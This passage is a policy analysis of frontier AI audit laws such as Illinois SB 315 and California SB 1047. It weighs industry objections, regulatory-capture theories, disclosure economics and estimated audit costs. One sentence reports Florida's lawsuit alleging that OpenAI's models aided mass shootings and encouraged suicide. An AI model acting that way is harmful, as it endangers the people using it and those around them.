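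Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network said no U.S. company is accredited to audit frontier models, according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, replied that specialist evaluation firms and large accounting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG could do the work. Both may be right, because a firm can have the necessary skills even though nobody issues the accreditation yet.

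Akerman, a law firm, estimates that the law covers perhaps a dozen companies, which would need only about a dozen audits a year. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the objection that there are too few auditors weak, because the audit duty doesn't begin until 2028 and will itself encourage firms to develop the expertise. A developer that still couldn't find an auditor would face a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

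NetChoice also objected to the bill's wording. It asked whether a 0.1% chance of disaster would count as an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and said the definition of "child safety risk" was too subjective to audit. The Senate had passed the bill five days before NetChoice testified, and neither phrase appears among the duties in the passed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendment.

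NetChoice was right that the bill leaves "meaningful human oversight" undefined. Akerman found other undefined terms, including "expert-level assistance" and "materially contribute". A company could argue that such terms violate constitutional due process because they don't give fair notice of what the law requires. Akerman expects that challenge would be hard to win, since courts accept more vagueness in civil regulations than in criminal laws.

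These terms also matter less to an auditor than NetChoice suggested, because a compliance auditor checks whether the company kept its own promises and wouldn't have to decide what level of risk society should tolerate. The audit becomes much harder when those promises are vague. The NYU Stern Center quotes one developer's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input", which gives an auditor nothing to check because the company complies whether or not it seeks that input.

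The vagueness objection was stronger against SB 1047. Meta told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that he was requiring developers to meet "standards that don't exist", because the industry had no benchmarks for the safety tests he wanted (Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) asked whether a developer taking "reasonable care" could ever release a model if it couldn't rule out misuse by someone else. A court might not have answered that question until after a disaster. In Illinois, the developer writes most of the standard and knows what it says before the audit begins.

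Meta made a similar complaint about the EU Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Refusing to sign frees Meta from any commitments that exceed the Act, but the company still faces uncertainty because it has to show compliance without the Code as a guide.

### Conflicting state laws

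OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047 was that a state had written it. OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understood them. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was largely right, because OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the required safety protocols but not to their contents.

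OpenAI's later conduct weakens the claim that state laws conflict. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released one governance framework designed to align with the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The laws still differ on audits, whistleblower rules and the agencies in charge, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so a developer must deal with three sets of officials.

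The Illinois law also lets the state's emergency management agency designate a federal standard as a substitute, and a developer that meets that standard then complies with the state law. The federal standard must include audit and incident-reporting requirements at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois, so a federal law that required only transparency wouldn't qualify. Congress could still preempt the Illinois law outright.

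A company might instead argue that Illinois is regulating the whole country, since no developer would train a separate model for one state. It could claim that this violates the Constitution's limits on how much states can burden interstate commerce. Akerman doubts this argument would succeed, because in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court urged "extreme caution" before striking down state laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike.

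### Trade secrets and model weights

An auditor who learns how a company tests and protects its models has information that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would want. On the morning of the Illinois House vote on SB 315, Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, asked legislators to oppose the bill. Its chief executive said the bill would "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors", according to Akerman.

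The law gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the law. But the developer can require them to work on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. It can also remove trade secrets and security details from both the published report and the state's copy, as long as it describes what it removed and why. Any unredacted reports or auditors' notes that reach state officials are exempt from public-records requests.

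A compliance auditor would rarely need the model weights. To check a promise about security, for example, the auditor could review who had access to the weights without ever handling the weights. The security objection is stronger for technical assessments, because outside assessors need to use the model itself, sometimes without its normal safeguards. Anyone who learns a company's defenses also becomes a potential target for spies, but a handful of auditors add little to the number of employees and contractors who already know them.

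The protections make the audit harder to do well. An auditor who can't copy documents or take full notes will have trouble defending a finding that the developer disputes.

### Audit reports as evidence in lawsuits

The Illinois auditor must describe any material deviation from the law and can recommend improvements. If a developer ignored a recommendation and someone was harmed as a result, the victim's lawyers could show a jury the dated warning. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. Chamber of Progress's chief executive called the system "all liability and no standards". The Consumer Technology Association (2026) complained that the bill had no clear safe harbor, meaning a rule that protects companies from liability if they take specified steps.

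Private citizens can't sue under SB 315, and only the attorney general can seek its penalties for failing to arrange an audit or follow a framework. But the law leaves every remedy under other laws intact. Akerman considers it an open question whether a plaintiff could use a violation of SB 315 to support a consumer protection claim. Exempting the report from public-records requests also doesn't stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its copy.

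Developers already face lawsuits without an audit law. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's consumer protection statutes, alleging that the company's models had aided mass shootings and encouraged suicide. A favorable audit could help a company in such a case by providing independent evidence that it had been careful. Developers that expect bad findings should fear litigation most, because an unfavorable audit would hurt their defense.

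The possibility that audit reports will be used in court could also make the audits less useful, if a developer's lawyers press for bland wording. Legislators could prevent this by keeping the reports out of court, but people harmed by a model would then lose evidence they might need. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have gone much further. According to Fortune (2026), it would have shielded developers from liability even when a model caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. OpenAI backed the bill but later disavowed the liability shield. Anthropic opposed the bill.

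### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A developer could argue that a state violates it by forcing the company to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The result would depend mostly on whether a court treated the required statements as facts or opinions.

The leading case in the states' favor is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" arrangements to mention costs that clients might still owe. Under *Zauderer*, a state can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement reasonably relates to a goal such as preventing deception. Developers would point to *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Court ruled against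 a California law that made crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion, tell clients about state-sponsored abortion services. When a law makes someone speak on a contested subject, courts often apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling on AB 587, a California social media law, is closer to the AI cases. The court, the federal appeals court that covers California, objected that the law made companies reveal their opinions on contentious matters, such as what counts as hate speech. That reasoning would matter in a challenge to SB 53, but it would not bind a federal court in Illinois, which is in a different circuit.

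Akerman expects the Illinois disclosures to survive because they describe a company's procedures, its auditor's findings and actual incidents. That reasoning is persuasive for facts such as whether a test took place or when someone stole model weights. A summary of catastrophic risks is harder to classify because it includes predictions that experts disagree about. A company that considers such risks speculative could say the state is making it discuss them as if they were real. The state could answer that the developer writes its own assessment and can conclude that the risk is low. The state's argument seems stronger, but Akerman doesn't expect courts to engage seriously with the law until mid-to-late 2027.

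A company may benefit from suing even if it never wins a judgment. After xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law and the federal government joined the case, the state repealed the law before it took effect. Akerman says that Colorado was already retreating from the law and might have repealed it anyway.

### Competition with China

OpenAI told Wiener that a federal framework would help the United States keep its lead over China, while SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google predicted that the bill would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI (The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024)). Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, said the bill would weaken the country's global lead in technology. NetChoice later warned that developers would leave Illinois for states with clearer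 rules or none.

Moving to another state wouldn't free a company from most of these duties. Illinois requires every large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there to register, wherever it is based, so a company would have to give up its Illinois customers to avoid registering. Wiener noted that technology companies also predicted an exodus when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that none occurred.

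The more serious concern is delay, since even a few weeks could matter in a close race. An annual compliance audit needn't delay any release, and a developer can publish its transparency report the day the model comes out. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue can afford the staff time an audit takes. The argument is stronger against a federal evaluation before release, or against the Commerce Secretary's proposed power to suspend a model, because either could keep a finished product off the market.

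In 2024, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba still took the lead in open models in 2025. Their lead might have been larger if the bill had passed.

Opponents are right that foreign developers can be harder to regulate. A Chinese company above the thresholds would have to meet the same requirements if it offered its model in Illinois. But the attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, and anyone in the state could still download the model if its weights were public.

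### Openly released models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own computers. The developer can't monitor or recall those copies. Someone can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further. Meta, which released its Llama models this way, argued that developers would stop releasing weights if they could be held responsible for what others did with them. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which support open software or models, also asked Wiener to change SB 1047 so that it wouldn't harm the open-source community.

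The California Chamber of Commerce compared the bill to requiring an engine designer to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with the engine. It gave the example of a third party fine-tuning a model on chemical or nuclear weapons data that the original developer had never used.

Wiener answered that his bill did not ban open release, and his amendments met part of the objection. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, and anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a model became responsible for the new version. The Chamber's complaint remained partly valid because removing safeguards can cost far less than $10 million, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care against such cheap modifications by strangers.

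The objection is much weaker against SB 315. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer must assess the risks and follow its own framework, both of which it can control. It must report a safety incident only once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it doesn't have to track every copy. The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

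Kudon also raised the concern that a start-up adapting a large open model might itself count as a frontier developer. The law counts the computing power used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a small company could arguably cross the threshold by making minor changes to someone else's very large model. It would then have to produce a basic transparency report and incident reports. The framework and audit duties would apply only if it also had more than $500 million in annual revenue.

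### Why a weaker developer may fear comparison

None of these letters mentions that disclosure makes it easier to compare developers. A company further from meeting a new standard has to spend more to reach it and has more to lose if customers can see how far behind it is.

Economists have studied why companies disclose unflattering information. Suppose three developers have safety quality of 9, 6 and 3. Buyers know these three values but not which developer has which, and each developer earns an amount equal to the quality buyers think it has. Each developer can either prove its quality at no cost or say nothing.

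If all three are silent, buyers assume that each has the average quality of 6. The best developer can raise its earnings from 6 to 9 by disclosing, so it does. Buyers now know that the two silent developers have an average quality of (6 + 3) ÷ 2 = 4.5. The developer with quality 6 therefore gains 1.5 by disclosing too. Buyers can then tell that the one developer still silent has a quality of 3.

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of what economists call unravelling, in which companies voluntarily disclose their quality because buyers assume the worst of any that stay silent. If AI companies behaved this way, the market would expose weak safety practices without any law.

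The result depends on proof being cheap. If proof costs 2, the best developer still discloses, because it gains 3 by disclosing first. The middle one would gain only 1.5, so it stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from the worst. If proof cost more than 3, even the best developer would lose money by disclosing first. Proving that a model is safe can be expensive, since it takes extensive testing and access for outsiders.

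Unravelling also fails when buyers can't verify what companies tell them. If the worst developer can claim a quality of 9 as easily as the best can, buyers will ignore both claims and keep treating all three as average. Unravelling depends, too, on buyers caring about safety. Many of the people a catastrophe would harm are not customers, so buyers may not reward a safer model much even when they can identify it.

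A law requiring credible, comparable disclosures would expose developers in a way the market doesn't. Compared with a situation where no developer discloses, the best developer would gain 3, the middle one would gain nothing and the worst would lose 3, before counting the cost of compliance. The worst developer would then have a reason to oppose the law, but it probably wouldn't admit this and could object to vague wording or leaks instead. Those objections might still be correct, whatever the company's motive. A compliance audit would reveal less than the disclosures in this example, because a developer that promised little could pass while a more ambitious one failed.

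### Transparency scores and company positions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a rough test of this incentive. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how their models are used. The table shows five developers' scores from the December 2025 edition alongside their positions.

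| Company | Index score, 2025 | SB 1047 (2024) | EU Code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Leaned in favor after amendments | Signed |
| Google | 41 | Sought amendments | Signed |
| OpenAI | 35 | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | 31 | Objected | Refused |
| xAI | 14 | Owner Elon Musk backed it | Signed one chapter only |

Meta and xAI, the two of the five companies that did not sign the whole EU Code, have the lowest scores, which is consistent with the incentive. But five companies include ten possible pairs, so this would happen by chance one time in ten. The pattern also does not hold if the French developer Mistral is added, because it scored 18 and signed the whole Code.

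The evidence from SB 1047 is weaker still. Musk supported the bill, although xAI has the lowest score in the table. Meta, one of the bill's strongest critics, objected in June 2024. A month before, it had scored 60 in an earlier edition of the index, compared with 51 for Anthropic, 49 for OpenAI and 47 for Google. The researchers changed their criteria between the two editions, so Meta's fall to 31 doesn't necessarily mean that it halved its disclosures.

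Meta's higher score in 2024 also shows that a transparency score is a poor measure of how far a developer is from complying with the laws. Publishing a model's weights reveals a great deal about the model and can raise the developer's score, but SB 1047 would have been especially difficult for developers that publish weights. The index gives credit for many disclosures that the state safety laws don't require, and it doesn't measure how safe a model is.

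Even if scores matched positions perfectly, the cause would remain uncertain. Anthropic presents itself as a company focused on safety, which could explain both its higher score and its support for regulation, even if it never considered how it would compare with its rivals.

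## The view that support serves large developers' commercial interests

Self-interest can explain a developer's support for audits as easily as its opposition. Two groups of critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI back early rules because the rules protect them. Free-market critics think audits would burden new companies too much. Academic and civil-society critics think the rules that companies accept are too mild, and that passing them makes stronger rules less likely. Both groups could be right, because paperwork can be expensive without making a model safer.

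### Audits as a barrier to new companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay proposing that the leading AI companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks and access badges. He wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least enable them, because competitors that agree on how fast to work may violate antitrust law. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) called the essay the strongest evidence that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they regulate. The article quoted David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who accused the companies of trying to form a cartel. Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei had named as a suitable evaluator.

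Townhall also argues that an audit is largely a fixed cost, so a small company pays roughly as much as a large one. Legal liability grows with the harm a company's products do, and Townhall suspects that Anthropic leaves it out for that reason. The record doesn't support this suspicion very well. Anthropic opposed the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. OpenAI's June blueprint would also keep liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, though it gives little detail on how.

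Dossier's newsletter article *The Federal AI Moat* gives the example of seven engineers in Miami or Austin who couldn't afford a mandatory audit. The article was a response to a *New York Times* op-ed in which two former White House officials, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, asked Congress to require audits. Dossier treated the op-ed as advocacy for Anthropic because Buchanan advises the company, a connection that the op-ed disclosed. But neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act would require the seven engineers to have an audit unless their company had already earned or spent a very large amount of money. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had proposed that frontier laws cover large developers rather than particular models.

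A shortage of auditors could hurt new companies more than audit fees. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* accepts that the FRONTIER Act spares small laboratories but raises concerns about what happens as they grow. It compares the bill's licensed verifiers to bridge inspectors. If only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, the delay has the same effect as a ban. Established developers could worsen the delay by signing long contracts with the few verifiers available. The bill's sponsors anticipated part of the problem and would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to study the verifiers' capacity and independence every year. These studies might reveal a shortage, but they wouldn't increase the number of verifiers.

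In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a FINRA for AI. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. FINRA is a private body that most American securities brokers have to join, so expulsion can put a broker out of business. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) warns that an AI version might set standards, investigate developers and punish them, and so decide which companies may compete. He would prefer several specialist evaluators, each supervised by an existing federal agency.

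This praise is stronger evidence than support for audits that large developers are serving their commercial interests, as free-market critics charge. Under an audit law, a new company has to hire an outside auditor and publish the result. A membership body could keep the company out of the market, and established developers might have a lot of influence over how that body was run.

### Mild rules as a shield against stronger ones

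The phrase "regulatory moats" also appears in a September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group with very different politics. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reported that the paper, which Bogen co-wrote, warned about regulatory capture and noted that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk. Those proposals may therefore miss harms to civil rights. Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, doesn't oppose outside testing but says testers can't change a company's behavior without other tools.

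Ramzanali and Lenhart also accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but call them "wholly incomplete" as a response to the industry's effects on markets and society. In May, Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) objected that the rules would be written by a proposed federal working group that reportedly included only government and industry. The research institute warned that this could formalize collaboration with the companies under evaluation while excluding independent researchers.

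These critics have some evidence that industry practice is undemanding. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' safety frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The median framework scored 18%, and even a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored only a little over half. The researchers work for SaferAI, which chose and weighted the criteria, so the exact scores depend on its judgment. A law that holds developers to frameworks like these would still leave most of SaferAI's criteria unmet.

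Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how safety work can help a company avoid binding rules. Developers describe their model evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety plans. They also describe the science of evaluation as "nascent" and so too immature for detailed laws. Anthropic made that argument against prescriptive legislation in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047. Companies then help fund research to improve the science, which makes the voluntary plans more credible. Yew and Judge do not claim that the evaluations are ineffective, only that they can also help companies avoid binding rules.

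Yew and Judge published their article in November 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI asked Congress to make outside review mandatory. A company trying to keep safety voluntary would be unlikely to ask for that. However, the Illinois audit checks whether a company follows a plan it wrote itself, so some of the self-governance that Yew and Judge describe could continue under a binding law.

The broadest study of capture in AI, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), is less useful on this question than its title suggests. It identified 27 ways in which companies influence their regulation, including lobbying, hiring former officials, writing standards in industry groups and "ethics washing" (posing as a guardian of safety without taking meaningful action). The researchers then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and counted 249 instances, with at least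 one in 89 of the articles.

The choice of articles had a large effect on the results. Of the 25 articles that researchers had shared in a private forum, 40% reported lobbying, compared with 3% of the 75 found through a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Classifying the articles was also difficult. Two people read each one, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and her colleagues call the study descriptive and say it doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

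In these articles, companies most often argued that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, so the study mostly documents resistance to rules. The Reuters articles also end in March 2025, before the first American law on frontier AI. Birhane and colleagues recommend independent audits to counter corporate influence, so they would have reason to object to a company-backed audit only if it lacked independence or examined the wrong things.

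A mild law could displace a stronger one if legislators feel less pressure to act after passing it, or if Congress preempts state laws that go further. Political pressure doesn't seem to have faded so far. California passed a law without audits in 2025, and Illinois followed the same approach but added audits less than a year later. Preemption is the greater risk because it could stop the next state from adding audits as Illinois did.

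### What economic theory predicts

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its products or help it fix prices. Industries often win these favors because their gains are concentrated while everyone else's losses are spread thinly. For example, if a rule let five companies each charge 20 million customers an extra dollar a year, each company would gain $20 million a year. That is enough to justify a lot of lobbying, but few customers would put much effort into opposing the rule to save a dollar.

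If Stigler was right, established developers should act together to seek control over who can enter the market, for instance through a license to sell frontier models. They should also favor limits on openly released models, which are a cheap substitute for their own. The enthusiasm for a FINRA for AI fits this prediction, but the state laws fit it badly because they place their heaviest duties on the established companies. The large developers also disagreed over both SB 1047 and the European Code instead of acting together.

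Disagreement makes more sense under the theory in Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). They showed that a company can profit from a burden it shares with its competitors if the burden weakens competition enough for the company to raise its price by more than its own cost per unit has risen.

For example, suppose a large developer has 20 million subscribers who pay $200 a year, and a smaller one has 2.5 million. A law makes each buy a $5 million audit, which costs the large developer 25 cents per subscriber and the small one $2. If the small developer leaves the market, the large one may be able to charge $1 more without losing customers. It would then earn an extra $20 million, or $15 million after paying for its audit. If it could charge only 10 cents more, it would earn an extra $2 million and end up $3 million worse off.

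The large developer profits here only because its competitor leaves the market. A fixed annual fee doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more subscriber, so a small developer that stays has little reason to raise its prices. The audit therefore protects the large developer only if it costs enough to drive a competitor out or discourage a new one from entering.

Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts that each developer will support requirements that are cheap for itself and expensive for particular competitors. A company with an established safety program, such as Anthropic, would support audits of safety programs. Developers that keep their model weights private would be comfortable with duties that are hard to meet once weights are published. But the company with the most capable model would oppose letting officials block releases, since it has the most sales to lose from a delay.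 OpenAI's blueprint fits that prediction, because it gives the federal evaluator no power to stop a model. Anthropic's June framework, which offered Congress ways to block dangerous models, fits less well.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, a former executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described an alliance between moral and commercial interests. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close, and they didn't have to argue for the laws in public.

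In the debate over audits, safety groups are the Baptists, and a developer would be a bootlegger if the law helped it against its competitors. Yandle's account suggests that such a company would praise the law's purpose in public and focus its effort on the details that decide who pays, such as thresholds, preemption and the choice of auditor. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act's verification clause, without an endorsement of the whole bill, is equally consistent with this account and with a sincere belief that verification is the bill's best idea. A developer's staff may also be both Baptists and bootleggers, since they may fear a catastrophe and own shares in the company. Even if a company profits from a law, the safety groups may be right that the law is needed.

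### What an annual audit might cost

Nobody yet knows what a frontier audit under the Illinois law will cost, since the audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028. The table uses an assumed cost of $5 million a year. The last row shows the heavy-spending start-up described earlier, with its figures averaged over three years.

| Company | Would it owe an annual audit? | Cost as a share of annual revenue |
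|---|---|---|
| $400 million in annual revenue | Not in Illinois | None |
| Just over $500 million | Yes | 1% |
| $5 billion | Yes | 0.1% |
| $40 billion | Yes | 0.0125% |
| $20 million in annual revenue, $667 million in annual spending | Only under the federal bill | 25% |

The free-market critics are right that the burden shrinks relative to revenue as a company grows. A developer just over the Illinois threshold would pay 80 times as large a share of its revenue as a developer with $40 billion in revenue. But the smaller developer is already a substantial business, and a start-up below the threshold would pay nothing.

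The $500 million revenue threshold could discourage a company from growing past it. A company that keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit would need another $20 million in revenue to recover the cost of the audit. If its revenue doubles every year, it would add that much about three weeks after crossing the threshold. A slower-growing company might hesitate for longer, though few companies that can afford to train a frontier model plan to stop at $500 million in revenue.

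In the last row of the table, the audit would cost the company a quarter of its revenue, which is the strongest example for the critics. However, it would add less than 1% to the company's annual spending, most of which is funded by investors.

OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that safety rules should reduce risk without writing today's industry structure into law. In her commentary on the blueprint, Khan replied that audits would still act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up entering the frontier tier, and that the effect would depend on the threshold and on who paid. A $5 million audit would be small compared with the cost of competing. A $50 million audit would take 10% of revenue from a company just over the Illinois revenue threshold, which would make the critics' case much stronger.

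Published estimates for other kinds of audit roughly indicate which figure is more realistic. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that bringing a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 into compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. These figures are for ordinary products, such as software that sorts job applications, so they are probably far too low for a frontier developer.

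The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer comparison. It made public companies assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check them, much as an Illinois auditor would examine a developer's safety controls. Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and found that they had spent an average of $4.36 million each on the first year's work, including staff time, outside advice and auditors' fees. That was roughly 0.09% of their average revenue of about $5 billion. Auditors of AI developers will need different skills and may charge more, but $5 million looks like a reasonable starting assumption.

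The accounting evidence also supports the critics' general point that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. An AI audit law without a size threshold could easily have the same effect.

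### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and gave economists a chance to measure how compliance affects competition. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, sites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors in the EU.

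The websites were more likely to keep the leading vendors than the small ones. Google's and Facebook's services gained relative share, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. The overall changes in vendor use and concentration disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. The study therefore supports the claim that a costly rule can favor large companies, though much of the advantage may be brief.

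Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found a larger effect on phone apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019, they concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the arrival of new ones. Their model of the app market implied that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions and doesn't count the value of better privacy.

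These results don't transfer easily to frontier AI. The GDPR applied to very small businesses, and someone with a barely profitable app lost little by abandoning it. A developer that has spent a billion dollars on AI won't abandon it over a $5 million audit. The American frontier laws also exempt the kinds of companies that left the app market. Averages across thousands of vendors or millions of apps are a poor guide to what any one of about five large developers will do.

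However, each departure matters more in a small market. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Five developers with shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% would have a score of 2,250. If the smallest left and the others divided its customers in proportion to their size, the score would rise by 18% to about 2,654. That is a slightly larger increase than Johnson and his colleagues found across the whole vendor market.

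How concentration rose among the web vendors may be the most relevant finding for AI. Websites decided which vendors to keep, so small vendors could lose business through their customers' decisions as well as their own compliance costs. Buyers of AI models may come to treat an audit as a sign of quality. A developer below the threshold would then have to buy an audit the law didn't require or lose sales to audited competitors. OpenAI's proposed ban on unevaluated frontier systems in government would have a similar effect on federal sales, although it wouldn't affect companies with less capable models.

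### Telling conviction from interest

Supporters reply that they are asking for rules that fall mainly on themselves. The FRONTIER Act's verification requirement, which OpenAI supports, would apply only to the largest developers. OpenAI would have to pay for reviews that a smaller competitor could avoid, the reverse of what the free-market critics describe.

This is a good answer to the charge that audits are meant to crush start-ups. It works less well against the suspicion that the largest developers are using regulation to compete with each other, because that depends on how much the rules would harm Google or Meta. An audit fee would do little harm to companies of that size. Townhall names Meta as the competitor most exposed to new rules, but also puts Meta's profit last year at more than $60 billion. A $5 million audit would be less than 0.01% of that. Rules that made it harder to release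 model weights could hurt Meta far more, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions on open models would reveal more about rivalry than their support for audits does.

The best evidence of conviction would be support for a provision that burdens the supporter more than its competitors. Anthropic's request for penalties that rise with global revenue isn't such evidence, since Google and Meta would face larger fines for the same violation. Support for a power to block dangerous models is better evidence, because that power threatens whichever company has the most capable model. Anthropic supported a fairly broad version of it in June and a much narrower one in its October draft. The draft, which was leaked to the press, is useful evidence because a company's private requests are more likely to show what it wants from the details of a law. A fuller record of such drafts and proposed amendments would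 help to distinguish supporters who act from conviction, Yandle's "Baptists", from those who act from commercial interest, his "bootleggers".

A developer that supports the same rule both when it is behind its competitors and when it is ahead is probably not motivated only by its commercial position. Anthropic gave qualified support to SB 1047 in 2024 and has asked for binding rules since, including in 2025, when its lobbying against a ban on state AI laws hurt it politically. But a reputation for caution can attract customers and employees, so a company might also accept that harm for commercial reasons.

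Trahan's proposed rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would keep the outside review but leave stricter state laws in force. A company that mainly wanted to escape those laws would have much less reason to support this version, so companies' responses to it could be a clearer test of their motives.

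## Whether early audits would lock in poor standards

A well-intentioned audit law could still do harm if it committed companies to bad tests. Researchers are still learning how to measure what a frontier model can do and how well its safeguards work. Auditors need a standard to measure companies against, so a law that requires audits now may push regulators to settle on one of today's tests. Developers would then build teams and software around that test, and auditors would train staff to apply it. Switching to a better test later would be expensive, and safety staff would spend their time raising scores on the old one while more serious risks went unexamined.

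The argument fails if any of these steps is false. For example, if an audit doesn't need a fixed test, it can't lock one in.

### Who makes the objection

NetChoice told Illinois legislators that audits without agreed methods would be "theater", and suggested that the state first study whether the necessary standards and auditors could exist. A commentary in Lawfare, a legal publication, raised the concern that bills treat AI as static and that their definitions may not fit later models. Some supporters of audits have similar concerns. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a detailed system of outside audits but warned that it could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry.

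Anthropic made this objection too, a year before it asked for mandatory outside review. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), it called rigid government standards "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. The company wanted the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results and to certify their own compliance. Lying about compliance would be illegal, but no outsider would check the developers' claims. Anthropic expected these disclosures to help policymakers decide whether they needed stronger rules.

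In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained why Anthropic had changed its position. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so an early law could have created pointless work while missing the main dangers. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety plan. With a fixed list of requirements, those that matter little could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort (an apparently illustrative figure), while some of the biggest risks might not be on the list. By 2026 he thought the risks had become clear enough to justify binding rules, citing the cyber capabilities of Mythos.

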